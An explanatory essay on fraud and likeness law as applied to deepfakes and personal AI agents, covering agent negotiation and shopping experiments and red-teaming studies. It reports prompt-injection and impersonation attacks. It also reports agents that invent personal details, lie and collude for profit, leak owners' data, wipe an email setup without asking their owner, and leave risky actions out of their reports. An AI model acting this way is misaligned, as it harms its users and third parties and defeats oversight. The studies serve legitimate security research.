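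In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), David Dubin, the manager of a psychology practice, had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for testing a patient. The bill overstated the qualifications of the employee who did the testing, which raised the price by $338. Prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft because the bill carried the patient's Medicaid number. The Supreme Court rejected that charge, holding that the misuse of identity must be "at the crux" of the crime. In a fraud case, this means a lie about who was involved, not just about how someone provided a service. Dubin's practice had tested this patient, so the lie was only about how it provided the service.

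England has no general offence of identity theft, so prosecutors must usually charge the fraud that follows. The law may change. New Law Journal's *Fraud in the digital age* (2026) reports that a government-commissioned review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended new offences covering impersonation. The review also found the Fraud Act "broadly fit for purpose", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report*.

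### Imitated faces and voices

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee was reassured by a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic imitation made with AI. The employee then made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

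The fraudsters deceived the employee and took the company's money, so an ordinary fraud charge would name Arup as the victim. The imitated executives would appear in that charge only as part of the method. They still have their own complaint, because someone used their faces and voices to rob their employer, and they would have it even if Arup had recovered all the money.

Imitation can also do harm without theft. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms had hosted dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Users had made many of the bots with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. In Reuters' tests the bots often insisted they were the real celebrities and made sexual advances. Some produced realistic pictures of the celebrities in lingerie. Meta removed about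 a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published its report.

Both the celebrities and anyone who believed the bots could object to this. Some bots were labelled "parody", a common defence in likeness cases but a weak one for a bot that says it is real. The celebrities' strongest claims would probably come under state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness.

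Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, tested one of those laws by suing Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voiceovers, in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Judge Oetken, 2025). According to the actors, people from Lovo had approached them under screen names on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that Lovo's employee promised to use for "research purposes only", and Sage received $400 for what she was told were internal test scripts. The pair later heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast. Lovo had been selling clones of their voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

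The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Oetken let the actors' contract claim proceed because he found that the Fiverr messages set out enough of the agreement to count as a written contract, even though Lovo's people had not used their real names. He also let their claim proceed under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid the unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, picture or voice. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that he treated a voice clone as a recognisable representation of a person's identity.

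*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) describes how the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims failed. Copyright in a recording doesn't stop others from imitating the voice in it.

Lovo also argued that the actors had missed a one-year deadline. According to the law firm Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), Oetken disagreed because Lovo's system was arguably copying the actors' voices again each time it generated a clip. That reasoning matters for digital twins, which can go on producing new material long after the person they copy has stopped keeping track.

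Lehrman and Sage also proposed to represent a second group of alleged victims, the customers who had bought the voices from Lovo. Oetken let claims under New York's consumer protection laws proceed because Lovo had allegedly misrepresented its rights. A company that buys a voice in good faith for its advertisements may have no right to use it.

### Likeness laws in December 2026

The Take It Down Act, a federal law adopted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are authentic or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms must also give victims a way to report such images, and must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act covers only intimate images, it would not have helped the Arup executives, and it probably doesn't cover pictures of a celebrity in lingerie either.

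State laws are broader but vary widely. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice against unauthorised use, including simulation. It also covers companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A California law in force since January 2025 limits contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

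The NO FAKES Act would create a national right, but it is still a bill. Donaldson (2026), of Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the Senate, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, alone blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

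The version of the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* introduced in May would give every individual the right to authorise highly realistic, computer-generated copies of their voice or visual likeness. A person or company that knowingly made an unauthorised copy available to the public could be sued. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. It would not have covered the Meta bots' conversation, since text is neither a voice nor a visual likeness, though it might have covered their pictures.

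Denmark's likeness law is also still a bill. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year. The bill would forbid people to share lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. Stampe had seen one of her own photographs turned into a video in which she appeared to speak. The bill allows satire unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

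The Danish draft would extend protection until 50 years after death and use existing European Union rules on illegal content to make platforms remove imitations (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Danish government had expected the law to take effect in July 2026. Cyprus created a comparable right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

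### When an attacker takes over an authorised proxy

Unlike the Arup executives, who never agreed to be imitated, Maya chose her agent, gave it her card and authorised what it did until an attacker took over. This might seem to weaken her claim to be a victim.

It makes little difference to the criminal law. Suppose the hostile web page that makes Maya's agent order ten cameras also has them sent to the attacker. Section 263a of the German Criminal Code fits this case well, because the attacker has influenced the agent's processing without authorisation and Maya has lost money. A defendant might argue that a human assistant would have ignored the same instructions, so nothing resembling deception took place. That argument would be weak if the text on the page imitated a message from Maya.

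The English Fraud Act fits slightly awkwardly because it covers false statements of fact or law, and "order ten cameras" is a command. The Act also covers implied statements, but a prosecutor would have to show that the command implied something false, such as that it came from someone entitled to give it. A forged message from Maya would plainly do so. For a bare command, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's law against hacking, might be a safer basis for prosecution.

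Under American identity theft law, the attacker has arguably used Maya's name and card details without authority. The camera shop is deceived about who the buyer is, which is the kind of deception *Dubin* requires. If the attacker wrote the page to catch any agent that read it, he wouldn't know whose card would be charged. That probably isn't a defense under *Flores-Figueroa*, which requires him to know only that the details belong to a real person, and anyone who targets personal agents knows that people own them. He could still argue that Maya's own software used the card and he didn't, but if the agent is a tool, he was the one directing it.

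In the files case, the impostor took a folder but no money. The Fraud Act covers only gains and losses of money or other property, so the prosecution would need evidence of a further aim, such as blackmail. The German offence requires a financial loss. The American law of 1998 suits the case better because it does not require one, but it applies only if the impostor used Maya's identity in connection with another offence, such as breaking into a computer. Maya would then be a victim. The friend with the medical diagnosis would not, because the impostor did not use the friend's name, and would have to rely on privacy law.

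Likeness laws would cover few cases of hijacked agents, because most agents send emails and fill in forms, which involve no one's face or voice. Even if Maya's agent spoke in a clone of her voice, the NO FAKES Act would apply only if an attacker made the copy available to the public. A call to her bank would not meet that condition, and neither would the video call used to defraud Arup. The bill would apply if the attacker used her twin to post a video recommending a fraudulent investment. The attacker could not use her agreement to the twin as a defence, because she never authorised the attacker to make it say anything.

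Maya's earlier consent matters much more in deciding who bears the loss. If a fraudster orders cameras with a deepfake of her, she can usually refuse to pay, because she did nothing to make the shop believe him. If her agent places the order through her account, the shop can argue that the order is legally hers. Criminal law might therefore treat Maya as a victim while contract law makes her pay for the cameras. The shop might also say that she was careless with her agent's permissions, an argument nobody could make against the Arup executives.

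There may also be no attacker. In February 2026, a student's agent opened a dating profile for him without being told to. No one had lied to the agent or stolen the student's identity, so there would be nobody to punish under these criminal laws.

### When a company misuses a licensed twin

An actor who licenses a voice clone for audiobooks may later hear it in an insurance advertisement. The *Lovo* ruling suggests that American courts can handle such a case under existing law. The actor could sue for breach of contract and, in New York, for unauthorised commercial use of a voice. The plaintiffs in *Lovo*, Lehrman and Sage, had willingly supplied recordings, but this did not prevent their claims.

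Whether the company has also committed fraud depends largely on when it decided to sell insurance. Under the Fraud Act, a false statement about one's own state of mind counts as a false representation. The company could therefore be guilty if it was already planning the advertisements when it promised to make only audiobooks. If it meant the promise and broke it later, it breached the contract but didn't lie to obtain the licence. Identity theft law is a poor fit in either case, because it requires use "without lawful authority" and the company had authority for some uses. Prosecutors would probably leave the dispute to the civil courts.

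The harder cases involve licences so broad that they permit almost anything. An actor who signed away "all uses in all media" for $400 may have no contract claim when a company uses the clone to sell insurance. California's law can make such a term unenforceable if the actor had no lawyer or union. The NO FAKES Act would go further. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the trade group Free Speech Coalition, says licences would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. Under the version introduced in May, the actor could stop new recordings once the licence ended, but the company could keep using finished ones, such as audiobooks, if the licence had allowed that. The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm would give people more control by letting them withdraw consent to a duplicate's ongoing use.

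The Danish bill also depends on consent, so a company could not use permission for audiobooks to defend an insurance advertisement. The Take It Down Act would apply only if the company published intimate images.

These likeness laws barely address twins that only write. A professor might license a chatbot trained on her lectures for students to use, then discover that the company is selling it as a therapist. If the company advertises it under her name, New York's statute may help her. If the company removes her name but keeps her opinions and turns of phrase, neither the NO FAKES Act nor the Danish bill would apply, and she would have to rely on her contract, which would not bind a stranger who copied the chatbot and put it online.

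## Experiments with agents that bargain and shop for people

Fraud and likeness laws apply when someone has lied or misused an identity, but a personal agent can also cost its user money just by bargaining badly. Few people would sue over selling something for a few dollars too little, and most would never find out, so court records contain little about such losses. Researchers have instead studied them in small markets they built, where they can give one person a better agent than another and compare the results.

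### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Unlike most such experiments, it had real people trading their own belongings. Each had $100 to spend. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They never asked users to approve a deal, and users could not step in.

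Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants did not know how the copies differed or which one would count. The one that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

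In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for items that sold in more than one market. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of that. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

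People were randomly assigned their agents, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the price figures may overstate how much better they haggled. This matters little to users, who want an agent that can both find good deals and haggle.

### Why people did not notice the loss

After the trading ended, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

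Anthropic did not test why people missed the difference, but the questions it asked may explain why. A fairness rating measures how evenly a deal treats the buyer and seller, not whether a better agent would have got a better price. Few people know what a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair is worth, so $38 and $65 can both look fair. Participants could have compared the four markets, but their agents had bought and sold different things in each. Someone who got a book she wanted would probably not mind paying $2 more for it.

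The sums were also small. Participants averaged about five deals each, so by Anthropic's estimates a weaker agent would have cost its user about $14, plus any deals it failed to make. Missed deals are especially hard to notice because they leave no transaction to examine.

The survey may also have been too small to detect a modest preference. People rated their satisfaction slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore show that the disadvantage was not obvious, but not that people cannot perceive it. Ordinary users would have less information than these participants did. If Maya's agent sold her bike for $38, she would have no other price to compare it with.

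Nobody in Project Deal lost money because of Haiku, since only the all-Opus deals went ahead. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, so anyone who sold a useless item would have had to see the buyer at work. The price gap between strangers could be larger or smaller.

### Poor representation with no wrongdoer

If Maya's agent sells her bike too cheaply to someone with a better agent, the buyer has not wronged her, because he is entitled to bargain well and he told no lies. Maya is worse off, but it is hard to name a right of hers that anyone violated.

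A provider deceives a customer about its service if it knows its agent is weak but advertises it as an expert negotiator, or if it quietly moves her to a cheaper model to save money. She would struggle to discover this because the resulting deals might look fair.

Anthropic also worries that better agents could reinforce economic inequality. Wealthy people already hire better lawyers and estate agents, but someone who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it. A market in which poorer people regularly lose small sums without realising it could be unjust even if every deal is honest.

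Users may not be able to make up for a weak model by giving it better instructions. Project Deal participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell more items or pay less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Other evidence suggests that bargaining style can matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between negotiating agents, found that warmth was associated with more deals and better results. Dominance was associated with longer conversations, which often ended in deadlock. Project Deal may have been too small to detect such an effect.

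Anthropic ran a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices traded books. Each employee brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and then an agent traded for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's to check how well the agent understood its user. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would have scored 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. When Anthropic reran the trading with other models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

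A lack of information also led one participant's agent in Project Deal to buy him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, and nobody had misled it, but it did not know what he owned. This is an example of what Sweeney calls an epistemic gap, and the agent could have closed it by asking him. The agents in the experiment acted without human approval, which Anthropic says is not how it thinks people should use agents in the real world.

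### Broken budgets

A user has a stronger complaint when her agent ignores an explicit limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent the budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. They told the buyer's agent to reject any deal over budget and the seller's agent to reject any deal below cost.

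Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget most often, in about 12% of cases. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, did so in nearly 3%. All these failures happened when the budget was below the retail price, so they would mainly hurt people with little money to spare. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

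When users set generous budgets, their agents tended to accept the first price below the limit, and average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised its price to match.

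Zhu and colleagues also had strong agents negotiate against weak ones. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than in negotiations between equally matched agents, while sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million because the goods included houses, so these percentages may be a poor guide to deals for phones.

A user whose agent overspends can reasonably blame the provider for a product that fails to follow a simple instruction. The seller may have done nothing wrong, since it could not see the budget. A payment system with a $500 limit would have prevented the iPhone purchase whatever the model agreed to.

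Newer research gives a better picture of agents' general ability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated bargaining between companies, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains from trade. They averaged about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically ideal negotiator. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases and found that leading models negotiated about as well as MBA students. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several models played the same trading games, and the two groups achieved similar total gains.

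These comparisons matter because Project Deal had no group of people who haggled for themselves. Haiku users did worse than Opus users but may still have done better than they would have alone, especially if they would never have listed the bike themselves.

### How shopping agents choose

Many purchases only require choosing from a page of products, without haggling. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents make that choice in a mock online shop called ACES. The page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to isolate the effect of each.

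The researchers fitted a standard model of consumer choice, which gives each product j a score, U_j, that adds up the effects of its features. The probability that the agent chooses the product is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U_k) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to 24%, or to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% chance to between 8% and 9% with all three models studied.

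A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when agents saw a plain list of data instead of a web page.

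Human shoppers also favour products near the top of a page, and the study did not measure whether agents do so more. It also cannot show that most of these choices were bad, because the "typical person" had no tastes or needs to satisfy. But some tests had a right answer. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

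A shop that arranges its page without agents in mind probably wrongs nobody, even if Maya ends up with a worse stapler. Her complaint would be much stronger if the shop sold the "Overall Pick" label to whichever seller paid most, because her agent treats the label as honest advice.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, mostly to test how agents order Mexican food or hire contractors. Each customer had specific requirements, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's benefit was the value of the meal minus its price if the order met every requirement; otherwise, the customer still paid but got no value.

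With a search tool that always found the three best matches, the better models came close to the ideal result. They did worse with a realistic search tool. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to reason very little. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

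The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. A restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food. The loss would fall partly on slower businesses with better offers, which would have no way of knowing why the orders went elsewhere.

### Manipulation by sellers

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. These businesses claimed fake awards, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Some included prompt injections, such as a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the cheating business.

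As in the holiday case, the customer is a victim even though only software read the lie. Honest restaurants lose sales too. One description included the false claim that the authorities had closed a named rival over an E. coli outbreak, and that rival would have grounds to complain even if no agent believed the claim.

A test published in November 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. That figure measures how often agents buy a fake deal when shown one, not how often shoppers lose money, which also depends on how many fake deals real shops carry and how many victims get refunds.

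Sellers can also influence agents without lying. In another ACES experiment, a second AI saw which products the shopping agent usually chose and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, under instructions not to invent features. In three quarters of the tests, the new text made no significant difference. In the rest, it produced large gains in market share, including nearly 24 percentage points for one phone cover. The average gain across all tests was about 3 to 6 points, depending on the shopping model.

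Whether this wrongs the shopper depends on why it works. Maya has no complaint if the new description mentions something true that she would care about, such as a raised edge that protects the screen. But if it works only because certain phrases sway the model, the seller is exploiting her agent's quirks to make a sale it could not have made to her directly. Allouah and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because there was no real shopper to ask.

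Sometimes the pressure comes from the company that runs the agent. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports on a study from Princeton and the University of Washington that tested 23 models on flight bookings in which the platform's interests conflicted with the user's. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In ACES, by contrast, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, possibly because they only saw an advertisement, while the agents in the flight study also had a platform's interests to weigh. A company that sets up an agent this way without telling its users wrongs them much as a human buyer does by taking a secret commission.

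### When the proxy itself deceives

In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog and had a long exchange about it with another employee's agent. One of the agents apologised for a late reply, saying "life got busy with moving into my new place", and mentioned an unusual chair. It had invented these details, and Anthropic suspects that it had slipped into the role of a human chatting online. Both employees later went on the outing with the dog.

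Another participant, Rowan, had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent told a seller that his boots had holes in them from walking dusty trails, which no colleague would have believed. But the house move sounded true, and a colleague who read the message might have asked how it went or offered to help. The person the agent represented also had a small complaint, because the agent had told a story about their life without their approval.

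The same habit could harm buyers in a sale. If Maya's agent wrote that she had ridden her bike only twice, the buyer might pay too much because of a lie that Maya did not tell and would not have allowed. Even if the agent cannot be a wrongdoer, the buyer would still be owed honest dealing, and someone ought to answer for the lie.

Agents may also deceive because it is profitable. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research at Harvard Business School in which AI agents told to maximise profit ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. They engaged in a broad pattern of misconduct, including lying, concealment and collusion.

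Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked more closely at what makes lying profitable. Their sellers, all run by GPT-4o, secretly chose whether to make a good product or a poor one and then chose how to advertise it. The profit on each item was:

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − deposit lost if a buyer proves the claim false

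In a market with only customer ratings, the sellers often misrepresented their goods. A seller who advertised a poor product as a good one earned more on that sale, and bad ratings appeared only after a delay. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that a deceived buyer could collect. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers had found the same pattern.

Because the researchers designed this market to make lying profitable, its results don't show how often lying is profitable elsewhere. Buyers could also pay a fixed fee to challenge a claim, and the system always judged the claim correctly. It is easy to check whether a hotel is on the beach, but a dispute over whether a bike is in "good condition" has no definite answer.

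*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) assigned some agents a deceptive role in advance. In a simplified New York City, some agents tried to reach their destinations while others, with hidden identities, tried to talk them into taking routes past more billboards. The travelling agents learned to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion. A person who gives an agent a job like that has chosen the deception and wrongs whoever loses by it. Someone who asks only for the best price hasn't chosen deception, but they are careless if they know that agents may lie to get it and still set no limits.

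Providers also have to decide how an agent should treat the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before sending its own agents into such negotiations, has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. American lawyers can generally bluff about the lowest offer their client will accept, but they may not lie about important facts. Under a similar rule, Maya's agent could tell a seller that she wouldn't go above $40 when she would pay $60, but it could not falsely say that she had just lost her job.

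## Security tests of personal agents

In red-teaming, security researchers lie to an agent, pester it and hide instructions in what it reads to see whether an outsider can turn it against its user. One such study, *Agents of Chaos*, staged a scenario very similar to the files case, in which an impostor got private documents from Maya's agent.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues gave each of their six OpenClaw agents an owner, an email account and a separate virtual machine, which kept the agents away from anyone's personal files. They also connected the agents to Discord, a chat service. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use their tools without restriction and run commands on their machines.

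Twenty researchers improvised attacks on the agents, and the paper describes eleven cases. Most of the worst failures involved agents running on Kimi. But the researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent, so the study cannot show which model is safer.

### Harm to owners

Agents disclosed the private information of several owners. Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted personal details. It refused an outsider's direct request for the Social Security number in one email. When the same outsider asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. Ash sent a list of 124 emails to an outsider who claimed to be in a hurry, then sent him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

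Ash also destroyed its email setup, which its owner needed, while trying to delete one email. A researcher had told Ash a made-up password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It confirmed this twice with the researcher but never asked its owner. The reset cut Ash off from its email until the owner reinstalled the software, but the password remained in the mailbox on the email company's website.

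In other cases, agents wasted their owners' resources. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days. Doug and Mira agreed to keep records of every conversation they had with an outsider. The outsider then sent about ten emails with large attachments until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn their owner that storage was filling up.

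An agent running on Kimi repeatedly stopped mid-answer with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the service of Kimi's provider, Moonshot. Without an explanation for the incomplete answer, an agent's owner may not realise that the provider's interests have overridden their own.

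### Harm to other people

The leaks also exposed people who had never chosen to use an agent. Jarvis listed everything in its mailbox for the outsider, including an exchange about another person's secret. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent.

In another case, an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could keep editing. Following the new rules, Ash later removed people from the Discord server, sent emails without permission and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the rules on to another agent without being told to.

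The closest parallel to the false review of Maya's tradesman took place shortly after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named man was planning violence, and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Both the man and the accusation were invented. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents, but the network had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. A real person in the man's position would have had a strong complaint against the impostor, but might have struggled to identify them because the emails came from Ash.

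In one of the remaining three cases, an impostor took control of Ash. In another, someone tried to pressure Ash into harming itself. The third was a harmless collaboration in which Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

### Telling the owner from an impostor

The researcher who spread the false accusation exploited a weakness that the team had found earlier, when one of them took control of Ash by impersonating its owner. The impostor changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In a channel where the impostor and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name. On the impostor's instructions, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative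 access.

As a partial remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. This would work on Discord, but an agent that also reads email and other chat services would need a reliable identifier for each.

In the reverse case, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that a thief had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly dismissed this as a trick, but they checked by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to their owner, and a thief would also have said yes. The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph, and the agents rejected all of it. If the story had been true, they would have kept obeying the thief and ignored their owner. Making an agent more suspicious protects its owner from impostors but can also lock the owner out.

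### What the agents resisted

The agents withstood several other attacks. One refused to spread a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents, and was not fooled by instructions inside an image or by text that claimed to switch off its safety rules. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher justified the request. Jarvis had disclosed a great deal, but it refused to alter the emails stored on the server.

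A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira agreed. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

### Pressure on the agent itself

The case that Shapira and colleagues call "agent harm" began when a researcher made a legitimate complaint that the agent Ash had named them in its public post. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash then deleted its stored notes on all the researchers, revealed internal files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It refused to erase its entire memory file, and it abandoned its plan to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay.

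The paper compares the exchange to gaslighting, a form of emotional abuse, but does not claim that Ash felt anything. The owner and the other users did lose something, because Ash's notes were gone and it had stopped replying. The experiment could not settle the philosophical question of whether the agent could have a complaint of its own.

### Who is responsible

Shapira and colleagues use the email reset to show how hard it can be to assign blame. They list five parties who might be responsible, without choosing among them: the outsider who asked for the reset, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers who allowed the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. In their view, agents lack a reliable way to verify identity and to keep track of whom they serve and whom their actions might affect. An agent tends to satisfy whoever speaks "most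 urgently, recently, or coercively".

They also write that for some outcomes, "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility". This seems too strong for the reset. If a real outsider had knowingly approved the destruction of someone else's email setup, that person would bear most of the blame. The claim is more convincing when agents trigger each other's actions, because nobody would have intended the result and each owner would have seen only part of what happened.

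The reset also shows a gap in Yao's proposal that agents should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. Ash asked the outsider for confirmation, but this step protects the owner only if the request reaches the owner.

### Failures without an attacker

Agents can cause similar harm when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks, such as summarising a file or downloading data, and then simulated an ordinary fault. These faults included a missing file, a web page that would not load, and a lack of permission to open something. A good assistant would try a few sensible alternatives and then report the problem.

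In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent planned, attempted or carried out at least one action that posed a medium or high risk. Agents searched through unrelated private files, weakened security settings and contacted strangers. One agent that could not download a dataset found the website owner's résumé, took an email address from it and wrote to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so no message reached the owner.

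The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of the risky actions they completed. A user who reads only the agent's summary would often miss such behaviour.

Jha and colleagues used a language model to classify the behaviours, and it agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels in a sample. They also checked 406 successful runs with no simulated fault and found one medium-risk behaviour and no high-risk ones, which makes it unlikely that they were counting normal behaviour as dangerous.

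During preparation, the people running an agent asked it only to open a text file on a researcher's website. The agent could not find the file, so it downloaded every text file it could find in the researcher's online code repositories. One of them contained AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and university administrators and campus security became involved.

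Most of the runs used GPT-5, which OpenAI has since surpassed, but newer models may not be safer in this respect. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 types of risky behaviour became more common as capability increased, and giving GPT-5 more time to think did not reduce the problem.

### Prompt-injection rates since 2025

Anthropic regularly publishes the success rates of prompt-injection attacks on its models. In November 2025 it tested a new version of its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. About 1% of attacks succeeded, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a meaningful risk. The next month OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

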